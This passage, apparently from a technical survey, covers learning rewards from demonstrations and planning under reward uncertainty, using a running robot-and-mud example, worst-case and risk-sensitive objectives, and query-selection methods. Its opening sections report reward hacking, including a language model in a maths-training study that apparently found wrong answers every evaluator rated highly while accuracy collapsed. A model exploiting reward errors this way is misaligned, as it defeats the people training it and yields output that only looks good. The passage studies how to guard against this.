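where $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own. Averaging shrinks the $e_i$. The variance across members measures the $e_i$. Neither contains any trace of $b$, and taking the minimum leaves it in place too. An optimiser that has run out of ways to raise $R$ then looks for answers with a high $b$, and the members agree that these answers are excellent. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging five members reduces the typical size of the error by 23 per cent, and averaging infinitely many reduces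 it by only 29.

The robot's engineer could run into this problem by fitting five maximum-entropy rewards to the ten trips. If every fit starts from $m = 0$, all five rewards give mud no penalty, and the robot enters it whether the engineer uses the minimum or the variance penalty. If the fits start from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, they keep those values, and using the minimum keeps the robot out of the mud, but only because the engineer deliberately made the rewards differ on mud.

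*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that with an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models, the true reward of the trained policy approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, and errors inherited from it do not average out. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that some designs also share one network between several output layers to save computation, but that a comparison found this less effective against reward hacking than giving each member its own small set of adapted weights.

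*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the failure during training. A language model was trained to solve school maths problems using judgements of its solutions instead of known answers. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed while that reward kept climbing. The model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

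One can also be pessimistic with a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes each answer by a vector of features $h$ and scores it as $w \cdot h$. Suppose the mean squared error of this score over the fine-tuning data is at most $B$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features there. The lowest score consistent with that is

$$w \cdot h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}.$$

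The penalty is large for answers with features that hardly vary in the fine-tuning data, so it can catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares if the error concerns unusual answers. It protects less against a bias towards something common, such as length, because there the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed $B$.

### Exploitation under each of the five rules

The robot's rules differ in how much a planner can lose as it gets more options. Suppose the planner can replace $d$ road cells with $k$ mud cells, and a mud cell costs between 0 and 10. The losses below are relative to the better of the two routes.

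| Rule | When the robot takes the mud | Largest loss on the mud | Largest loss on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, maximum entropy | always | $10k - d$ | – |
| Centroid | if $k < d/5$ | less than $d$ | $d$ |
| Worst-case value | if $k < d/10$ | none | $d$ |
| Minimax regret, one route | if $k < d/5$ | less than $d$ | $d$ |

The robot's loss in the first row has no limit, because a large enough map can contain any number of mud cells. Under the other rules, the robot loses at most the length of the detour.

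Experiments have tested only parts of this arithmetic. The maximum-entropy rule is closest to what they tested, because developers usually fit reward models for language by maximising a similar likelihood. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, optimising one such model without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. None of these experiments used a maximum-margin reward, so we can only infer that optimising one would lead to the same exploitation of unfamiliar terrain, while its high penalty for grass would prevent exploitation of things the expert visibly avoided.

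Averaging protects against errors that appear in only one fit, and Coste and colleagues measured both this benefit and its failure under noisy labels. Averaging also leaves the robot open to rare but severe errors, such as the ditch in the grass, though this is an inference from the example. Worst-case planning protects against both kinds of error as long as the true reward is in the set. The evidence for worst-case planning comes from the success of taking the minimum under best-of-$n$ sampling and from Liu and colleagues' mixed results. The only measurements of minimax regret come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, where training supplied the true reward. The method's sensitivity to a reckless extra option is also an inference.

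All the limits in the table depend on the engineer's bound of 10. If the true penalty for a mud cell is 30, the robot can lose up to $2d$ under worst-case planning, up to $5d$ under the centroid or minimax regret, and $30k - d$ under the first two rules. If its sensors label mud as road, every rule assigns a penalty of 1 per cell and the robot drives straight into the mud.

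## Safety margins and the probability of large losses

Worst-case planning finds the policy with the highest guaranteed value, but an engineer may only need a guarantee that is high enough. Suppose the robot's battery runs flat if a trip's total penalty exceeds 14. The lowest acceptable value is then $v_{\min} = -14$. If the guarantee has to hold for every reward in the feasible set, a policy's safety margin is

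$$\min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} R \cdot \eta^\pi - v_{\min}.$$

Taking the grass and then the road has a total penalty of 13 at the worst corner of the rectangle, so its margin is 1. Staying on the road has a margin of 3, but an engineer who only needs a positive margin can send the robot by the grass route, which has the lower average penalty.

A posterior over rewards gives a weaker guarantee, one that holds with a stated probability. With equal weight on every reward in the rectangle, the margins are:

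| Route | Hard margin | Margin with 95% probability | Chance of a flat battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass, mud | −5 | −2.55 | 21% |
| grass, road | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| road, mud | −3 | −2.5 | 30% |
| road, road | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first route has the worst hard margin, but it is less likely than the third to flatten the battery, because it does so only if both penalties are high. As with the ditch, a robot on the third route runs flat on every trip or on none, so the 30 per cent is not a share of trips.

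### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The third column of the table uses value at risk (VaR), the highest value that a policy reaches with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : \mathbb{P}(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose the engineer draws ten equally likely rewards from a posterior that allows for a ditch, and the penalties for grass are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 15. Taking the grass and then the road adds 4 to each penalty. At $\alpha = 0.8$, eight of the ten totals are 10 or less, so the VaR is $-10$. The two worst totals, 11 and 19, average 15, so the CVaR is $-15$.

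| Measure | grass, road | road, road |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | −10 | −11 |
| VaR at 0.8 | −10 | −11 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | −15 | −11 |
| Worst sample | −19 | −11 |

The grass is better by VaR, but the road is better by CVaR. The grass would still be better by VaR if the ditch had a penalty of 1,000, because VaR does not depend on how bad the worst fifth of outcomes is.

### Checking a policy before using it

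In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum use value at risk to bound the regret of a policy chosen beforehand. They make the absolute values of the feature weights sum to 1, since otherwise doubling the reward would double the regret.

If the demonstrator is optimal, a policy's regret is $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$, where $w$ is the vector of reward weights and $\mu_E$ and $\mu(\pi)$ are the feature expectations of the demonstrator and the policy. The worst weights put everything on the feature where the two differ most, so the largest difference in any one feature is a hard upper bound on the regret. These weights may be inconsistent with what the demonstrator did.

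The probabilistic bound uses only weights that are plausible given the demonstrations. The method draws $N$ rewards by Bayesian IRL, solves a planning problem for each to find the policy's regret, and sorts the regrets from lowest to highest. The regret at position $0.95N$ estimates the 95 per cent quantile but could be too low by chance, so the method uses a higher position. With 1,000 samples, it takes the 961st regret instead of the 950th to be 95 per cent confident of reaching the true quantile. That confidence level covers only sampling error, and it is calculated as if the draws were independent, although successive draws from a random walk are not.

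Brown and Niekum tested both bounds on three simulated drivers, with a single demonstration of safe driving as evidence:

| Driver | Collisions | Hard bound on regret | 95% VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The hard bound ranks the safe driver last. The safe driver chooses a different lane from the demonstrator on many steps, while collisions are rarer, so the worst-case weights penalise the difference in lane. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly.

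In 200 random gridworlds, the value-at-risk (VaR) bound after one demonstration was on average 0.94 above the true regret, and it was at least as large as the true regret in 98 per cent of them. An older theoretical bound, derived from Syed and Schapire's work, was 143 above the true regret and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the VaR bound.

Solving a planning problem for every sample is too slow for video games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid it by using ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), assumes that a person prefers demonstration $j$ to demonstration $i$ with probability

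$$\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_i} + e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j}},$$

where $\Phi_i$ contains the feature totals of demonstration $i$. A neural network learns the features beforehand and then stays fixed, so testing a new $w$ takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for one. Scoring a policy is also cheap, because its average feature totals, once estimated, give its value under every sample.

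In the game Beam Rider, the bounds helped identify a bad policy. An agent that did nothing had an average predicted value of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained agents, probably because many of the sampled reward functions gave a small reward for every step survived. But the inactive agent's 95 per cent bound was $-1{,}557$, compared with 31.5 for the trained agent.

The results in Breakout were less clear. An idle agent scored nothing but had a bound of 1.0, slightly better than the weakest trained agent's 0.5. An agent that scored 401 points had a bound of $-370$. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about the upper rows of bricks that the stronger agent was hitting. A policy can therefore have a low bound because it is unfamiliar rather than bad. Bayesian REX also fixes the length of $w$ at 1, so its bounds can rank policies but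 are not comparable with a limit in outside units such as battery charge.

### Choosing the policy with the best percentile

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, choose the policy by its VaR instead of checking it afterwards:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y} \ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(J_R(\pi) \ge y\big) \ge \alpha.$$

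They later proved that this is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards or transitions, but they also found an important exception. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian with mean $\bar R$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the value of any policy is Gaussian too, because it is a weighted sum of rewards. Ghatrani (2021), in *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*, works through the derivation. The guaranteed value is

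$$y = \bar R \cdot \eta - \kappa_\alpha \sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma\, \eta},$$

where $\kappa_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the required probability, such as 1.645 for 95 per cent. For $\alpha \ge 0.5$, maximising this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

This has the same form as Gadot and colleagues' worst case over a ball of rewards, where the required probability $\alpha$ sets the ball's radius. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is zero and the policy is optimal for the average reward. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. If the robot's penalty for grass is Gaussian with the rectangle's mean and spread (6 and 1.73), the robot crosses the grass only if the required probability is below 72 per cent.

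In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling place these criteria in one family by weighting each percentile of a policy's performance. Equal weights give the average. Putting all the weight on one percentile gives VaR, and spreading it evenly over the lowest percentiles gives CVaR.

For some members of the family, one can find a good policy by playing a game. Chance draws $N$ possible MDPs, an opponent keeps the $k$ in which the policy does worst, and the score is how well the policy does in one of those $k$, picked at random. The expected score is the average over possible MDPs when $k = N = 1$, and is close to CVaR at 0.9 when $k = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000$. The game also works when the transitions are uncertain.

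### Mixing the average with the tail

Planning for the tail alone can make an agent as timid as worst-case planning does. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore mix the average with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, solves

$$\max_\pi \ \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi, R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi, R)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a measure of performance and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. To make this a linear programme, they use a formula for CVaR that needs no sorting:

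$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

In the ten-sample example, the best $\sigma$ is $-10$. Two samples fall short of it, by 1 and 9, so the average shortfall over all ten is 1. Dividing this average by 0.2 gives 5, and subtracting 5 from $-10$ gives $-15$, as before.

Let $p_i$ be the weight of sampled reward $R_i$, and let $z_i$ stand for its shortfall. If $\psi$ is the policy's value, the programme is

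$$\max_{\eta,\, \sigma,\, z} \ \lambda \sum_i p_i\, R_i \cdot \eta + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_i p_i z_i\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge \sigma - R_i \cdot \eta, \ \ z_i \ge 0, \ \ \eta \text{ achievable}.$$

With the ten samples and $\alpha = 0.8$, the robot prefers the grass at the first crossing if $-10\lambda - 15(1-\lambda)$ exceeds $-11$, which happens when $\lambda$ is above 0.8.

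The extreme settings recover earlier rules:

| $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | Performance measure | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | value | average reward (the centroid, if all feasible rewards have equal weight) |
| 0 | near 1 | value | worst-case value over the samples |
| 0 | near 1 | value minus the expert's value | Syed and Schapire's game over the samples |
| 0 | near 1 | minus the regret | minimax regret over the samples |

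With 2,000 equally weighted samples, "near 1" means 0.9995 or more, where only the worst sample counts. But the feasible set may contain rewards worse than any in the sample, so even this setting does not give a hard guarantee. Brown and colleagues did not test the last row, but it fits the same programme because the best value under each sampled reward is a constant that ordinary planning can compute.

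The choice of performance measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a short cut crosses one red cell, while the expert took a detour over four white ones. Under reward A, the penalty is 1 for a white cell and 6 for a red one. Under reward B, the penalties are 3 and 4. The detour has a worst-case total penalty of 12, under B, and the short cut has one of 6, under A, so a planner that maximizes worst-case value takes the short cut. But the short cut is worse than the expert's route by 2 under A, while the detour is the expert's route and so can't be worse under either reward. A planner that maximizes worst-case performance relative to the expert therefore takes the detour.

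Something similar happened in a gridworld where one demonstration avoided red cells but left their penalty uncertain. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the version that used value took a shortcut through a red cell, because some plausible rewards penalized white cells too. The version that compared its performance with the expert's avoided red cells, and took a shortcut only as $\lambda$ rose. Comparing with the expert was more cautious here only because the expert had avoided red cells.

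Another test concerned a factory machine whose parts are costly to replace. Neglecting an old machine usually costs little but occasionally a great deal. Under the average reward, the best policy never replaced the parts. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, the policy replaced them always in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two middle ones. With intermediate settings, the average value was slightly lower, but the worst outcomes were much less severe.

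In the gridworld, BROIL also beat maximum-entropy IRL and a version of Syed and Schapire's method on both average and tail performance. The comparison favours BROIL because it used the posterior that BROIL had optimised, rather than a true reward, to score every policy. BROIL solved a problem with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous control. At each training step, the method scores the current policy under every sampled reward and puts extra emphasis on improving it under the rewards where it does worst. One experiment closely resembles the robot's mud problem. A robot arm learnt from five ranked pairs of demonstrations, none of which entered one region of the table, and then had to reach targets that sometimes lay beyond that region. The region's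 reward weight could be anywhere from $-1$ to 1.

| Reward used | Steps in the unfamiliar region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL with $\lambda = 0.15$ | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The most likely reward and the average reward both gave the region a small bonus that no demonstration supported, and that was enough to make the arm enter it. These results come from only three training runs and vary a lot between episodes.

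In a second task, a robot had to collect rubbish without leaving a white area. BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 1.6 for training on the average reward and 3.4 for the best alternative method. Javed and colleagues report BROIL's result at the best $\lambda$ they tried in this task, which favours BROIL in the comparison. Very low values of $\lambda$ made training unstable. In one navigation task, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ did worse on average and in the tail than the one trained at 0.2.

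The gain can also be small. In Bajgar and colleagues' more recent gridworlds, optimising directly for the worst tenth of cases barely improved results in those cases.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

A hard bound fails if the true reward lies outside the feasible set. A probabilistic bound can also fail if the true reward is inside the set but the prior gives it too little weight. At $\alpha = 0.95$, VaR ignores any group of bad rewards with a total weight below 5 per cent, even if the true reward is among them. Brown and Niekum's bound held 98 per cent of the time in gridworlds where the true rewards came from the same range as the prior and the demonstrators were optimal, as the model assumed.

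In another test, the demonstrators took a random action a fifth of the time. The bound then depended heavily on $\beta$, which sets how careful the method assumes the demonstrators are. Values from just above 1 to 10 gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the hard bound. At 50, the bound was often below the true regret, because the method treated the demonstrators' slips as deliberate choices. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

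The robot's ten trips show how sensitive such a bound can be. With a uniform prior from 0 to 9 on the penalty for grass, the nine detours and one crossing imply:

| Assumed $\beta$ | 95% upper bound on $g$ | Chance that $g$ exceeds 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.29 | one in a million |
| 1 | 5.58 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.80 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 8.77 | 51% |

Crossing the grass in the new yard is a mistake if $g$ exceeds 7. An engineer who assumes the operator is twice as careful as they are would put the chance of this at 0.3 per cent instead of 13 per cent. The engineer cannot correct this error from the data, because behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward.

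A wrong list of options can do even more damage. Suppose a locked gate had blocked the grass on the nine days when the operator took the detour. The operator then had a choice on only one trip, and crossed the grass. For an optimal operator, this implies $g \le 3$ instead of $g \ge 3$. Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

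Small numerical errors can matter as much. Skalse and Abate show that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The cause is potential shaping, which adds terms to the reward that cancel at the true discount factor. At the wrong one they appear not to cancel, so the observer has to distort the rest of the reward to explain what the expert does. The extreme cases are contrived, and Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a more accurate behavioural model reduced the error. But learning the behavioural model and the reward together from one stream of data does not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that degenerate solutions remain even with a preference for simple explanations.

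The engineer can instead assume less about the expert and accept a smaller margin. If the operator's drive over 5 grass cells and 3 mud cells was optimal, then $5g + 3m \le 45$. Crossing both terrains in the new yard then has a total penalty of at most 13, which leaves a margin of 1. If the drive may have been worse than the best option by up to $\epsilon$, the limit rises to $45 + \epsilon$ and the margin shrinks to $1 - \epsilon/5$. The margin disappears once the engineer allows for a mistake of 5 road cells, a ninth of the detour's length.

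Widening the set can make the robot less cautious. In the old yard, allowing for a mistake of 2 lowers the smallest possible penalty for grass from 3 to 2. This raises the road's largest possible loss at the first crossing from 4 to 5, so minimax regret sends the robot over the grass on 71 per cent of trips instead of 67.

Kim and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by combining several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit on how far they fall short, and the method keeps only rewards consistent with every limit. A new demonstrator cannot enlarge the set, and will shrink it if they spend enough time in unfamiliar places and their declared limit is low enough. The guarantee holds only if no declared limit excludes the true reward. If one demonstrator is worse than declared, the true reward may be excluded, and the smaller set can then increase the calculated safety margin.

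## Collecting more data instead of choosing

An engineer who can still ask the operator questions does not have to choose a reward yet. The engineer can keep the whole feasible set, measure how much its rewards differ on the decision at hand, and ask the operator about a case where they differ.

Minimax regret is one measure of that disagreement. If it is zero, some policy is best under every reward in the set, and the engineer can use it. In the robot's new yard it is 3.73, of which 1.33 comes from the grass and 2.4 from the mud. If the engineer asks the operator whether one mud cell is worse than four road cells, the answer shows whether $m$ is above 4. Either answer determines the best route at the second crossing and lowers the minimax regret to 1.33. For a robot that has to commit to one route, the largest regret falls from 6 to 2. Depending on the answer, the penalty for mud could still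 be anything from 4 to 10 or from 0 to 4, but the engineer doesn't need a more exact figure for this yard.

### How the rule affects the questions

The value of a question depends on the rule that will use the answer. The average below weights every reward in the rectangle equally.

| Question asked | Minimax regret | Average cost | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.73 | 10 | 11 |
| is $g$ above 7? | 2.4 | 9.67 | 11 |
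| is $m$ above 4? | 1.33 | 9.2 | 11 |
| both | 0 | 8.87 | 11 |

Someone who plans for the worst case gains nothing from these questions. Even if they learn that mud costs at most 4, driving through it guarantees no better result than taking the road. A question with a lower threshold would be more useful to them, because learning that $m$ is at most 2 would cut the guaranteed cost to 9. An engineer who kept only the maximum-entropy reward, $(4.10, 0)$, would see no reason to ask anything, because they couldn't tell from that reward that the zero for mud is a guess.

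Regan and Boutilier turned minimax regret into a procedure for asking questions. Each unknown reward starts with a lower and an upper bound, and each question asks whether the reward is above the midpoint, so either answer halves the range. To pick the reward to ask about, they multiply the width of its range by how often the relevant policies collect it:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \big(\text{upper} - \text{lower}\big) \times \max\big(\eta(s,a),\ \eta'(s,a)\big).$$

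Here $\eta$ is the occupancy measure of the current minimax-regret policy, and $\eta'$ is the occupancy measure of the rival policy against which its regret is largest. If neither policy visits a state-action pair, learning the reward for that pair won't change the regret between them.

For the robot, several rivals cause the same largest regret. If the calculation returns the one that crosses both terrains, mud scores 10 and grass 6, so the engineer asks about mud first. The midpoint question is whether $m$ is above 5. A yes determines whether the robot should cross the mud, but a no leaves a range from 0 to 5 and a minimax regret of 2.13. If only this yard matters, it is therefore better to ask whether $m$ is above 4. If the engineer instead scores the terrains by the worst-case policy, both score zero because that policy never leaves the road.

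Regan and Boutilier tested the procedure on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Simulated users answered every question correctly. Minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served mainly to prove it. When questioning ended, the reward ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Always halving the widest range instead cut the total to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. With the regret-guided procedure, users received no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few. After the first few questions, this procedure even led to better guarantees than questions guided by worst-case planning.

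A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 state-action pairs, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The regret-guided questions involved 12 per cent of the pairs, while those guided by worst-case planning involved just over 68 per cent.

A similar weighting appears in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies learners that can buy only a limited number of reward labels. It bounds the learner's loss by a fixed term plus a multiple of

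$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about a reward and $d^*$ is the distribution of the optimal policy's visits. Labels therefore help most where the optimal policy goes. That policy depends on the unknown reward, so the method uses estimates of which states the agent can reach.

Bayesian methods can choose queries by how much the answer should reveal about the reward, or by how much it should lower a bound on regret. Bajgar and colleagues tested both criteria in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, where the expert answered each query with a short demonstration. Both clearly outperformed random queries.

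If the engineer asks only what one decision requires, the next decision may require another question. Suppose the operator says that $m$ is above 4, and the next yard offers a detour of 6 road cells around a mud cell. The minimax regret at that crossing is 1.33, so the engineer has to ask again. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, aimed for answers that could be reused beyond a single set of policies. They asked people to compare hypothetical results of a whole heart-allocation system, including deaths on the waiting list and outcomes after transplant, rather than pairs of patients. This took about 40 questions per person.

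They then optimised an allocation policy for the combined answers. It achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for current US policy. They scored both policies using the same elicited preferences they had optimised for, so the comparison doesn't test whether the questions captured what people wanted. The method also assumes that value is a weighted sum of the objectives. Without some structure like this, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

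### Watching the expert in several environments

Engineers can also learn more without asking for judgements, by watching the expert in other environments. Each environment adds constraints, and the true reward has to satisfy all of them. No environment can determine the zero point or scale of an optimal expert's reward, or rule out a constant reward. But Amin and Singh show that everything else can in principle be learnt if the reward depends only on the state and the learner can design any environment.

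Their method first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, to find the best and the worst. It then offers the agent a choice in every other state $s$: stay there for good, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. An agent that takes the gamble shows that

$$R(s) \le \alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max}.$$

Each repeat of the test with a new $\alpha$ halves the range for $R(s)$, and one environment can test all the states at once. With 1,000 states and a target accuracy of 1 per cent of the range, about 27 environments are enough.

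Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh tried a 10 by 10 maze in which they could only move the walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They chose each new maze to eliminate as much of the remaining feasible set as possible in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The best result from a single maze was an error of more than 5.

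What if the learner has no say in which tasks come up? Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), let an adversary choose them. The agent plans with the reward at the centre of an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible. If its policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$, a person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the algorithm cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and encloses the remaining half in a smaller one. With $d$ unknown weights between $-1$ and 1, the number of such mistakes is at most

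$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For two weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 48. The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how much harm each one does, and someone has to check every policy. The agent still needs a selection rule to act before the data determine the reward. Here, the rule is to choose the centre of an ellipsoid.

### When two environments are enough

Experts who act noisily reveal more about their reward than experts who always take the best action. Cao and colleagues proved that watching two noisy experts can determine their reward up to an added constant. The experts must share the reward, maximise value plus entropy, and have discount factors or dynamics that differ in the right way. A shaping term that has no effect on one expert's behaviour then changes the other's, so watching the other shows whether the reward includes that term.

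Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. Each expert's policy gives the reward as a formula with one unknown value per state. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of states. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

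$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1,$$

where $P^i_a$ contains the transition probabilities under action $a$ in environment $i$. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required.

Passing the test with exact data is not always enough in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Not knowing the experts' discount factors can also cause problems. In a toy example with two experts from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward that explained both experts, but about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly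 to new tasks.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts we observe. If part of the state changes on its own, like the weather, a bonus for sunshine doesn't affect anyone's choices, so we can't infer it from behaviour. This ambiguity doesn't always matter. Rolland and colleagues show that all the rewards that fit the data give the right policy in a new environment exactly when observing an expert there wouldn't rule out any more of them. In a windy grid world, data from four experts who had faced different winds never determined the reward, but it was enough to plan correctly under other wind distributions.

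These results assume that the data cover the relevant states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by pooling data from agents with different rewards in one environment. If the rewards share a simple underlying structure, one agent's data can fill gaps in another's. The robot's engineer could then learn something about mud from other drivers who had crossed it, provided that their preferences shared such a structure with the operator's.

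### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters where one collects them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for choosing from a fixed list of environments, with a guarantee on how well the resulting reward transfers.

They measure how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond to a small change in the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann operator with $\beta = 1$ can cross one mud cell or drive round it over $L$ road cells. If the operator crosses with probability $p$, each trip gives information $p(1-p)$ about $m$. This is 0.25 when $L = m$ but 0.007 when $L = m + 5$, because the operator would then almost always cross the mud. Trips in the old yard give no information about $m$, because it has no muddy route.

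For many unknown weights, a matrix $H_P$ holds this information for environment $P$, and the sum of the matrices for past demonstrations, $H$, holds what the learner already has. The method picks the environment with the largest gain,

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H\, v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions in which the reward could change. The gain is large if an environment would reveal something that earlier ones barely touched. Calculating it requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments. After that, the bound on the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is.

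In one experiment, the learner could collect 100 demonstrations across ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The training environments in the middle column are all about equally different from one another, while in the last column some are close together and others are isolated.

| How the learner used its demonstrations | Loss × 100, evenly varied | Loss × 100, unevenly varied |
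|---|---|---|
| active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| reward learnt in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most with the uneven list, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one place transferred worse than copying the expert. Skipping the initial cycle gave the best results, although the guarantee requires that cycle.

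In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. This method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that can reach only equally worthless cells wanders at random, which shows that none of those cells is better than another.

All the experts in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed noise model. The guarantee for environments outside the list also has a term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. This term covers changes to the reward that would affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. It grows with the square of the assumed limit on the size of the reward weights. If none of the engineer's test yards has mud, the possible loss on mud depends on the limit the engineer assumed.

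### Mistaken answers and missing questions

Real answers are less reliable than simulated ones. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for them by assuming that a person may prefer the worse option if the difference is no more than $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ road cell, an operator who says the mud is worse than four road cells shows only that $m$ is at least 3. The robot's minimax regret then falls to 2.19. Treating the answer as exact would lower it to 1.33 but might exclude the true reward.

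People also have limited attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot can then form a confident but wrong belief about distance from the demonstrations, and use its early questions to undo it. In the paper's method, the robot discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features, then asks about those features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, correcting the starting belief improved results by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, correcting the belief and telling people what to focus on each helped, and the two worked better together.

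The method needs an initial list of features and relies partly on a language model to judge which ones are irrelevant. The method sets the weights of those features near zero and, when it tells the person what to focus on, assumes that the answers carry no information about them. If the language model wrongly judged mud irrelevant, $m$ would start near zero and the operator's answers could not correct it.

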